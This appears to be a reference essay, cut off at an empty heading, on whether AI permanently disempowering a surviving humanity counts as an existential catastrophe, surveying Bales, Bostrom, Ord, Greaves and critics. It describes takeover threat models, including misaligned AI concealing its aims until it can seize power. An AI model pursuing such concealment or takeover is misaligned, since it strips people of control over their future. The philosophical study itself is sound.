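# Permanent human disempowerment by AI as an existential catastrophe without extinction

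## What it means for humanity to survive but lose its power

Permanent human disempowerment is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which humanity survives but loses its influence over its own future to AI systems and never regains it. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity prematurely or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Disempowerment is a less obvious example than extinction because the people it happens to may be healthy, numerous and rich.

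Suppose ten billion people are alive several generations from now, healthy and well housed. Hardly anyone works, and every household draws an income from a public fund. Parliaments still meet, but AI systems run the companies, laboratories, power grids and armed forces. These systems also make the decisions that shape civilisation, including which technologies to develop, what to build and where, which laws take effect in practice, and whether to send machines to other stars and what those machines should do when they arrive. People sometimes object, but no vote, strike or lawsuit changes the result, and nobody can switch the systems off or replace them.

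*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this kind of future as one in which people are numerous and prosperous, and may even hold formal authority, but have lost their effective influence. The paper distinguishes this from mere delegation. On its account, meaningful agency requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They do not have to supervise every action of a machine or understand every part of the infrastructure. A country that let AI run its hospitals and its tax office would have delegated a great deal, but it would have kept its power if it could take both back, whereas people in the scenario above cannot take anything back.

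### How humanity might get there

Accounts of how such a world could arise often involve superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In these accounts, the AI is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would endorse. A misaligned system may push people aside without malice, simply because doing so helps it achieve a goal that leaves out human welfare.

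In an AI takeover, AI systems actively seize power from humans. They might conceal their aims until they are strong enough to win, and then act abruptly. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose power without any AI system having to seek it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and firms that insist on human oversight lose out to firms that do without it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

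Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from the harsher absolute kind. In relative disempowerment, labour's share of GDP slides towards zero. That share has stayed near 60% in America for over a century. People still live well from capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but more and more of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford. The comfortable ten billion are an example of relative disempowerment, though a takeover that spared them could have left them in the same position.

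Two further ideas, expected value and the cosmic endowment, help measure how much humanity would have lost. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If humanity has a nine-in-ten chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, the expected value is 90. An event that lowers the chance to one in ten reduces the expected value to 10, even though the good future might still come about. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Earth is a minute part of it, so people who kept only Earth could live very well and still have no say over how almost all of the endowment is used.

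### Power over others and power to do things

The word "disempowerment" can describe very different outcomes, and an argument can shift between them. Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that this conclusion fits two very different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are treated decently. In the other, AI systems keep people in perpetual poverty and oppression. The commenter considered the first world acceptable and more or less the default, and suspected that an argument for the broad conclusion would sound alarming because of the second. Dung conceded that the paper could have explained the notion more clearly, and replied that it was mainly concerned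 with oppression or extinction but that the comfortable version would be significant too.

"Disempowerment" also has a narrower usage that has little to do with humanity's fate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures "situational disempowerment" in chatbot conversations, which occurs when an exchange leaves a user with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgments and actions that are not authentically their own.

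In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks whether humans would necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. To answer this, he borrows a distinction from political theory between power over people and power to do things. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do, a definition that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Power to do things is a capacity to act, and it need not involve anybody else. For example, a person with money, tools and good health can do a great deal without giving orders.

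Theorists disagree about how power over others relates to power to do things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some treat power over others as one kind of power to do things, the capacity to impose one's will, while others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the two concepts are fundamentally different. Bales does not need to settle this disagreement, because he needs only the premise that one can exist without the other. The distinction matters for the prediction, in the literature on AI takeover, that AI systems will seek power. Power there means resources such as money, energy and computing technology, which help with almost any goal. This is power to do things, so the prediction does not by itself establish who will give orders to whom.

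Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales takes an example from Amy Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998). A basketball coach sets the training regime and decides who plays in which position. The coach has power over the players, because they do things they would not otherwise do. But they consent to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills, bring them together as a team and advance their careers and wellbeing, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

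### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales holds that power over others disempowers them when it is illegitimate, and he calls this domination. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate. One plausible factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it, or ignore those interests. The coach presumably could do neither, since the players can leave.

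Domination in this sense does not require the dominating party to do anything. The idea comes from the neorepublican tradition in political philosophy, which treats freedom as the absence of a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the standard example of a slaveholder who happens to leave the enslaved people alone. Neorepublicans say these people are still unfree, because they are spared interference only while the slaveholder does not feel like interfering. Bales accepts that this could carry over to AI. Systems that controlled armies and economies, and could ignore human interests without consequence, would plausibly dominate humanity even if they never intervened. He grants that a sceptic may refuse to call unexercised power disempowerment, and he focuses mostly on power that AI systems actually use. He thinks they would have reason to use it only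 within a certain range of capability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises domination in his account as AI systems actively exercising power over humans, which fits his focus but is narrower than his definition.

Incapacitation is a loss of the power to do things, in particular to build a good life. People are incapacitated when AI systems undermine their ability to get food and shelter, form relationships or find meaningful things to do.

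Disenfranchisement means that humanity, as a species, loses the influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape how civilisation develops, and that AI systems play the key role instead. Bales treats it as a matter of degree. Despite its name, it covers more than the loss of voting rights. Humanity could exercise its influence through democratic consultation, one dictator's whims or any other process with people at its centre, and disenfranchisement rules out all of these.

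Bales observes that most writing about AI takeover is about disenfranchisement, even when it does not use the word. This is probably because the writers are concerned with the whole future, and whoever directs civilisation decides what happens to the cosmic endowment and how well everyone lives for as long as they remain in control. Suffering on a vast scale might end, and a dominating power might never act, but humans who have permanently lost influence have no part in deciding either. Disenfranchisement is also closely tied to extinction. Many of the people who make important decisions today care whether humanity continues, which protects everyone else, and replacing them with systems that lack that concern would remove the protection. Extinction would normally end human influence too.

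The more common phrase for all this, "loss of control", is ambiguous in a way that Bales's terms help to clarify. Chin and colleagues point out that in discussions of AI it usually means a failure to constrain the AI, whereas people care about control over their own affairs, from the food supply to their friendships. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who has a fine harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. On this definition, a group can keep control at one level and lose it at another. Disenfranchisement is then a loss of control at the highest level, where humanity sets goals for civilisation, and people could still have a great deal of control at lower levels.

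### How the three come apart

Bales's best illustration of that compatibility is a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and builds a flourishing society with them, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. Nobody on Earth need be poor or oppressed, and people govern themselves there, so there may be no incapacitation at all. However, they have no say in the broadest sweep of civilisation, because it is happening elsewhere. The people in the opening scenario are worse off, as they do not govern even the Earth, but they too live well while others make the decisions.

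Domination can also occur on its own. AI systems could hold every serious weapon and answer to nobody, yet never use the weapons or threaten to. Human governments would still debate their plans and carry them out, and people would live good lives and, for now, shape civilisation. On the neorepublican view, these people would still be dominated, even if the systems were kind. Where AI systems do use their power over people, the effect on daily life may be slight. Bales suggests that a wealthy AI system could direct human labour simply by hiring people, which might leave them better able to build the lives they want. It could remove humans as a threat by denying them a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now.

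Incapacitation does not require anyone to give orders. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz on how people who alter the physical world, by planting trees or poisoning forests, determine what is possible for later generations. An AI system that took the farmland, water and energy for its own projects would ruin human lives even if it had no interest in how humans behaved.

Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because it may leave people without influence and without a master. Thousands of companies and ministries might each hand their decisions to AI systems that do their own jobs but together produce an economy and a state that no longer respond to people. This would disenfranchise people, but whether they would also be dominated depends on an unresolved dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neorepublicans such as Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that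 only agents can dominate, whether individuals or groups organised well enough to act together, while other theorists think that social structures can too. The encyclopedia mentions warehouse and delivery workers whose schedules, penalties and even dismissals come from an algorithm, and who typically have no one to appeal to. If these workers are dominated, a whole society in the same position would seem to be dominated as well. Otherwise, Bales's term fits takeover better than gradual disempowerment, and the objection to the gradual route has to rest mainly on disenfranchisement.

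### Cases at the boundary

Bales defines disenfranchisement for humanity as a whole, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if a few people used AI to rule everyone else. Humanity would keep its influence over civilisation even if a single tyrant exercised all of it, although almost everyone would be dominated and many might be incapacitated. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, AI that displaced human workers could take away most people's economic and political leverage and leave a small group in charge. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, but power is still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Bales lists rule by a small group among the ways AI might disempower people, but sets it aside because his subject is power that AI systems seize for themselves.

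Chin and colleagues stress that control always belongs to someone, so one group can have it while another has lost it, and a human tyranny raises different questions from rule by machines. But the difference between the two could be small. Sienicki and Sienicki separate formal authority from influence, and a ruler who signs whatever the AI systems propose, and could not overrule them in a dispute, has only the authority. In that case the ruler has lost power as well as the subjects, and so humanity as a whole has lost it.

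Another difficulty is that accounts of disempowerment can disagree when AI systems carry out a plan that humans made. In a footnote on extinction, Bales notes that people might draw up a plan for civilisation which AI systems enact after the last human has died, and in a sense humanity would still be directing events. Suppose instead that people survive, and AI systems enforce one generation's charter for the future to the letter for ten thousand years. Human beings chose the course of civilisation, so on Bales's definition their influence persists. But the people living in year five thousand cannot amend the charter. They fail Sienicki and Sienicki's test, which requires a practical ability to revise the arrangements. They also lack the ability to set and reset goals, which Chin and colleagues regard as part of control. The accounts disagree because Bales's definition covers humanity across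 all of time, while the other two concern the people alive at a given moment.

Bales also mentions in passing that AI systems might shape what people believe and want, so that people go on making the decisions but make ones that suit the AI. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, strictly speaking, since humans still exert the influence, but he thinks it raises much the same issues.

### Whether disempowerment is always bad

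These definitions don't settle how bad disempowerment would be. Bales mostly leaves that question open, though he allows that some disempowerment might be desirable, since a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the end of democratic control. In the case where humanity keeps the Earth and AI systems take the galaxy, he finds it hard to separate what to call the outcome from how to judge it. The worse the arrangement seems, the more natural it is to call it disempowerment. He suggests that how bad the outcome is depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is morally desirable in its own right, and partly on whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it requires as many resources as anyone can devote to it.

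If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the say in a shared society. Bales points out that this does not mean people should want such an arrangement while they are still deciding whether to create those systems.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes the assumption that passing decisions to AI is a bad outcome. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI with the right goals could handle many problems better, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. This does not contradict Bales, who assumes AI systems whose goals have no place for human flourishing. The paper also claims that aligned AI could increase people's effective control of their situation. If that is right, and if people could still change course when they disliked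 the results, the handover would be delegation in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, no matter how much of the world's work AI did.

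## How definitions of existential catastrophe classify humans who survive without influence

The standard definitions of existential catastrophe all allow for catastrophes that people survive, but they differ on which outcomes count. The differences show in the case of the ten billion comfortable people whose AI systems make every important decision, assuming the arrangement never ends. The case doesn't specify what the AI systems do with the rest of the cosmic endowment, which on most of the definitions matters far more than anything that happens to the people.

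### Bostrom's flawed realisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself. Bostrom sorted these outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives through technology. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

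Superintelligence appears under two of these headings. A badly programmed system that kills everyone is a bang, and Bostrom imagines one that turns the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve a mathematical problem it was given. A system that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given is a shriek. A footnote describes a case close to that of the ten billion, in which a superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom thinks this would be a shriek, unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. The classification therefore depends on what kind of thing the AI is, not on how much say the humans keep.

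Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised both the definition and the classes. On the new definition, an existential risk is one that could bring Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end, or could permanently destroy most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The new classes depend on technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

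If the AI systems are capable enough, the case of the ten billion is one of flawed realisation, or of subsequent ruination if humans had first run a mature civilisation well and then lost it. It isn't extinction, since the people are still alive. It isn't stagnation either, even though people no longer achieve much, because Bostrom's paper uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. A note adds that a superintelligent machine civilisation would count as technologically mature if it could rapidly invent the relevant technologies. Humanity in this sense would then have reached maturity, even though the people had little to do with it.

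In the phrase "dismally and irremediably flawed", a flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later, which is true of the ten billion's situation by assumption. A flaw is dismal if the outcome allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. Whether their situation is dismally flawed depends on what the AI systems do and how valuable that is. In Bostrom's main example, machines replace biological minds but are not conscious, so the future is wealthy and capable but nobody is there to enjoy it. He also mentions a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks "some other crucial ingredient", which he does not specify. A reader who thinks human self-government is such an ingredient could put the ten billion in this category even if the machines were happy.

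In Bostrom's diagram of risks, an existential risk must affect almost all future generations and be at least "crushing" in severity, which means that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. People with good health, housing and a secure income have not suffered such a reduction, at least compared with people today. But Bostrom holds that all four classes of existential risk involve crushing, so the comparison must be with the lives that people or their successors could have had. His 2002 wording came closer to describing disempowerment. He described a "terminal" outcome as one that kills its victims or radically reduces their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to", giving permanent enslavement as one example.

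### Ord's unrecoverable dystopia

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen in three ways: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as a world where civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

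Ord does not require misery for an existential catastrophe, so a future in which ten billion people live well could count as one, even if "terrible" seems the wrong word for it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his argument that locking in humanity's present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, who does not suffer at the time, though the long-term result may be disastrous. The ten billion people are in much the same position, because they are comfortable but will never fulfill their potential.

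The threshold is high, though. In another passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague but says that in any existential catastrophe the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. The article concludes that an event that destroyed some of the potential, but not the vast majority, should be called something else. It also argues that an existential catastrophe need not look catastrophic or happen at a definite moment, so on this view gradual disempowerment could qualify as easily as a sudden takeover.

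Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as a page on the EA Forum explains. A dystopia is undesired if nobody living in it wants it, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. An AI takeover would be an enforced dystopia if the AI systems count as inhabitants. Gradual disempowerment looks more like an undesired dystopia, since it could happen without anybody choosing it, but it would be a desired one if people came to like it. One of Ord's examples of a desired dystopia is a humanity that deliberately replaces itself with machines incapable of feeling, without realising how much less valuable they are.

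According to the same EA Forum page, whether a world is a dystopia can depend on the moral theory. If everyone had the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, and this could never change, most people would call it a triumph. A classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia, because a world designed to produce as much positive experience as possible would contain far more. On that theory, the comfort of the ten billion does almost nothing to keep their world from counting as a catastrophe.

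Ord's writing about AI focuses on control. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book, he writes that humanity can currently choose its own future while chimpanzees cannot. He argues that a misaligned system more intelligent than people would have reason to take control of the future from them. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity's mental abilities have brought it to a point where it can decide for itself whether it fulfils its potential. In that remark, control is a means of fulfilling the potential. His definition mentions only the potential, so it doesn't directly classify a future in which something else fulfils it on humanity's behalf.

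### From potential to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tried to define existential catastrophe more precisely. In one of their examples, a totalitarian regime rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. If AI systems replace the regime, the example applies to humans who survive without influence. Under a definition that equates existential catastrophe with extinction, the catastrophe would occur at the eruption, although most of the damage came when people lost control.

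Bostrom's definition dates the catastrophe correctly, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it becomes unclear if there is a slight chance of escape, because the loss of potential may then be neither total nor permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large share of expected value. An AI takeover that left people a small chance of regaining control would qualify, because most of the expected value would be lost at once. Losing that chance later would be a second existential catastrophe. "Value" here means whatever "we" care about and want in the world, so the definition allows people to include human self-government.

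In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines these options more systematically, starting with extinction. She rejects "the extinction of the human species" as a definition for two reasons. First, humanity will eventually die out because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, if equally intelligent and sentient beings replaced humans, that need not be bad from an impartial point of view. She therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

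Even the improved version is too narrow, because people who study existential risk are just as worried about some outcomes that leave survivors. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live very badly, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. She instead uses premature extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad or worse. This assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers deny. Greaves suggests that they would need a different benchmark but would probably still want to count something like a totalitarian takeover.

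An existential catastrophe could be defined by the value an event actually destroys or by the expected value it destroys. Under the actual-value definition, if AI systems took over tomorrow and their rule looked permanent, nobody could yet be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because their rule might collapse after ten years. Some seemingly harmless acts would also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road can affect who is born later, which could lead through a long chain of accidents to a global tyranny a century afterwards. Greaves prefers the expected-value definition. She finds it a little strange to call helping the stranger an existential catastrophe, although she does not think this objection is decisive.

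She also argues that "potential", once clearly defined, means expected value. It cannot mean the value of the best future that remains possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. It also should not mean the value to expect if humanity always acted as well as it could, since many existential catastrophes are worrying because people would not act that well.

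### Greaves's formula

Greaves states the resulting test as an inequality. Leaving out the labels she uses for the person judging and the time of judgement, it is:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of a possible future, and p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports, so E[V, p] is the current expected value of the future. C is the event being examined, here a permanent loss of human influence to AI, and p_C is the set of probabilities supposing C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is the set of probabilities supposing X happens. α is the fraction that counts as "large".

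The left side is therefore the expected value that C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. C is an existential catastrophe if the first is more than α times the second. Greaves suggests setting α at 0.9 but thinks 0.5 would also be reasonable. She does not see the lack of a precise figure as a defect, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

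Greaves gets from p to p_C by counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of every possible future without C to the futures that would have come about if C had happened. The more familiar operation, conditioning, treats C as evidence. Under conditioning, discovering an existing but secret lock-in (a state of affairs that has become effectively impossible to change) could count as an existential catastrophe, even though the discovery only reveals one.

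Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the expected value of the future is 100, and the surviving humans contribute 1 after the AI systems take over. Extinction would lose 100, so an event must lose more than 90 to be an existential catastrophe if α is 0.9, or more than 50 if α is 0.5. Whether the takeover qualifies depends on the value of the civilisation that the AI systems build.

| Value of the AI civilisation | Total value with surviving humans | Loss | Existential catastrophe at α = 0.9? | Existential catastrophe at α = 0.5? |
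|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 31 | 69 | No | Yes |
| 60 | 61 | 39 | No | No |

People have lost the same amount of influence in every row. With these numbers, the takeover stops being an existential catastrophe at the stricter threshold once the AI civilisation is worth 9, and at the looser threshold once it is worth 49. When that value is uncertain, the calculation uses its expected value. If the civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0, because the machines feel nothing, or 60, its expected value is 30 and the middle row applies. The value can also be negative, and an AI civilisation full of suffering and worth −50 would bring the loss to 149, which is worse than extinction.

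The surviving humans' quality of life makes little difference to the size of the loss. If they were miserable and contributed −1 instead of 1, the loss in the top row would rise only from 99 to 101, so the comfortable and oppressive worlds that the commenter on Dung's paper wanted to distinguish are almost equally bad on this scale. Even a contribution of 1 may be too high if value is proportional to the number of lives. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth while it remains habitable, whereas the reachable universe could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² ordinary lives if most minds ran on computers. The humans' contribution could be far larger on bounded views, where extra resources add less and less value.

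The formula's result also depends on what the person applying it already expects. A pessimist might think there is a 99% chance of a takeover worth 1 and a 1% chance of a good future worth 100, which gives the future an expected value of 1.99. If the takeover happens, the expected value falls to 1. That loss of 0.99 is just under half of what extinction would destroy, so for this pessimist the takeover is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. An optimist would say that the same event destroyed nearly all of the future's expected value. Greaves describes the general pattern, in which an almost certain event is close to being the status quo, so its occurrence changes expected value very little.

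A related problem arises after the takeover. The ten billion already know that AI systems run their civilisation, so supposing that the takeover happened does not change their probabilities, and by those probabilities it would not count as a catastrophe. Greaves replies that one can judge an event by the evidence people had before it happened. This gives a sensible verdict on the takeover, provided the evidence comes from a time when a good future still seemed reasonably likely.

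### When AI successors count as humanity

Under these definitions, a permanent loss of human control is not enough for an existential catastrophe. In the bottom row of the table, people have permanently lost all influence over civilisation, but there has been no existential catastrophe because the machines are doing well. If the AI civilisation were worth 250, the takeover would raise expected value from 100 to 251. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that leaves much more expected value than before an existential eucatastrophe.

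This result is possible because the definitions use "humanity" broadly. Bostrom includes all Earth-originating life intelligent enough to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI that could run a civilisation would almost automatically qualify. Greaves also requires sentience. She notes that Ord, too, uses "humanity" to mean more than the human species, and he extends it to any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. An intelligent machine with no feelings and no interest in moral reasons would therefore belong to humanity on Bostrom's definition but not on Greaves's or Ord's.

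The breadth is reasonable because people who evolved or altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans might still be flourishing, and it would be odd to call that a catastrophe. Bostrom even thinks permanently ruling out such changes might itself be a catastrophe. But a definition broad enough to include humanity's willing descendants can also include a machine civilisation that pushed people aside.

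A narrower meaning of "humanity" would not remove the difficulty from Greaves's formula, because V includes the value of every kind of being. Greaves writes in a footnote that even an AI without feelings could replace an extinct humanity without this being an existential catastrophe, if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

An argument that disenfranchisement is an existential catastrophe therefore needs a further premise. One possible premise is that the AI civilisation would be worth little, perhaps because AIs with misaligned goals would create nothing valuable. Another is that much of the future's value depends on human control. Suppose that 55 of the 100 units depend on humans steering their own civilisation. Even if the AIs achieved all the remaining value, the loss would still be 55 units, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if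 it is 0.9. The formula allows this assignment of value, but anyone making the argument would have to justify the figure of 55.

Bostrom gives a more cautious reason to care about who is in charge. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, so he thinks they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He also proposes treating a future as an existential risk if people can reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even when they know exactly what will happen in it. On this view, present uncertainty about the worth of machine lives would be a reason to avoid an irreversible handover, but would not show that the handover was a catastrophe. This reason would no longer apply if the AI systems were better than people at working out what matters.

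Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, turned the successor problem into an objection to Bostrom's 2002 definition. In Torres's example, researchers upload a religious extremist's mind to a computer, where it copies itself. The copies share the extremist's beliefs and make themselves superintelligent. They destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily. On Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and realised its potential.

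Torres tentatively suggests tying the definition to a particular population, either the people alive now or any future population that "we care about". An existential catastrophe would affect that population everywhere and across generations, and would either kill its members or permanently and drastically reduce their quality of life. This definition covers the extremists' massacre. It covers the ten billion, who are alive and otherwise live well, only if quality of life includes influence over civilisation. The definition leaves open whether it does, and so whether people who are comfortable but ignored have been harmed.

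### Contested values

Critics object that the definitions hide the choice of how to assign the numbers in the table. Torres argues that no fact about the world settles what "potential" means. Transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings through technology, might measure it by growth and productivity. An anarcho-primitivist might think that people would reach their full potential by returning to hunting and gathering, and others would measure it by happiness.

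In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp extend this criticism to the definitions of Bostrom, Ord, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord. They place all three in a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which aims at the greatest sum of wellbeing), and strong longtermism (which often gives priority to the very distant future). They consider this set of beliefs unusual and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone. They think many people would find that hard to accept.

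Cremer and Kemp think the more abstract definitions do not solve the problem. Nobody can identify threats to "potential" or "expected value" without first deciding what is valuable, and because the terms sound neutral, a reader may not notice which values an author has assumed. They also complain that the definitions do not specify how large a loss must be. The middle row of the table supports this complaint, since whether the same takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on whether α is 0.5 or 0.9, and Greaves considers both values reasonable.

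Bostrom conceded part of this in 2013. He notes that human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. He compares existential risk to concepts such as "democracy": a jar of sterile pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some real countries cannot be classified without taking a position on a normative question. He adds that not every such question is controversial. Almost everybody would agree that something had gone dismally wrong if a few people scraped out a miserable living in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. This is a fair defence for the case of wretched survivors, but the case of the ten billion is closer to that of the disputed countries, because its classification depends on a more contested value judgement.

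Greaves thinks some evaluative content is appropriate in the definition, since the reason for discussing existential catastrophes is that they would be so bad. She also doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help people who disagree about values, because it could move their disagreement from which events are existential catastrophes to how bad those events are. For scientific work, she suggests keeping the concept evaluative and studying particular events, such as lock-in involving AI, in more neutral terms.

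Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend separating the study of how likely extinction and global catastrophes are from the ethics of extinction and from "existential ethics", their name for the study of which forms of society are good or bad. Researchers could then estimate the chance that humans will permanently lose their influence without first agreeing on how good or bad that would be. Cremer and Kemp also want research to consider the preferences of people alive now, in which case it would matter whether those people would accept a future that machines ran well.

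An existential catastrophe could be defined as the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation. The ten billion would then qualify, with no need to estimate the worth of machine lives. A humanity that knowingly and gladly handed over control to successors who treated everyone better would also qualify, but an everlasting human tyranny would not. Greaves allows authors to add or substitute descriptive conditions like this one, and her own preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. But she warns that anyone who uses such conditions relies on their own moral and empirical beliefs about which cases matter. A definition based on human control would identify the worst futures only if machine civilisations were worth little or human control were worth a great deal.

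## Why permanence matters, and what to say of very long but temporary disempowerment

The verdicts so far on the ten billion comfortable people rest on the assumption that AI systems would run their civilisation for ever. If the systems instead lost control after ten million years and people took charge again, then on the usual reasoning about existential risk, AI rule would have been an interruption and humanity would have avoided an existential catastrophe. Yet ten million years is more than thirty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and nobody who lived under AI rule would think of it as an interruption.

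### Why only a lasting loss compares with extinction

The argument starts from the claim that most of the value at stake lies in the far future. Bostrom supports this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war takes all of that time away. Similarly, a person under AI rule that will end in a thousand years may live exactly the same life as a person under permanent AI rule, but nearly all of the billion years will remain after the temporary rule ends.

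The argument also requires that a temporary setback leave most of this value intact. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value humanity realises at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If humanity lasts τ years and averages v̄ units of value per year, the total is v̄τ. A temporary setback lowers the curve only until humanity recovers, while a permanent one keeps it low from then on.

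Ord also estimates the value lost to a short delay if humanity pauses at its present level and its end date stays fixed. The loss is roughly (v_τ − v₀)δt, where δt is the length of the delay, v₀ is the value humanity realises per year now, and v_τ is the value it realises per year at the end. The length of the future does not appear in this expression, whereas the loss from extinction is v̄τ, the average value per year multiplied by the number of years humanity might have had. The gap between a delay and a permanent loss therefore widens as the possible future gets longer.

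A loss of control is about as bad as extinction only if it removes most of the value of humanity's future. It would normally have to last for most of that future to do so, unless it did lasting damage or life under it was so terrible that its value was far below zero.

Bostrom adds that the most valuable part of the future probably comes late. A civilisation that starts on one planet can't expand faster than light, so it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have. It might also do best to save its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations become more efficient. The most important thing is to get onto a path that eventually uses most of the resources well, and Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years on the way "brief".

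All of this depends heavily on the claim about the far future, which fails if later value counts for less simply because it is later. At a discount rate of one part in a million per year, far lower than economists normally use, the first ten million years would carry more than 99.99% of the weight. Ord rejects such discounting because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live, but he notes that uncertainty about how long humanity will last has a similar effect. If humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of dying out every year, it could expect to last about a million years, and would almost certainly die out before ten million years of disempowerment ended. So the argument holds only if civilisation becomes very safe, not merely if it could in principle last a long time.

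### Three tests of "permanent"

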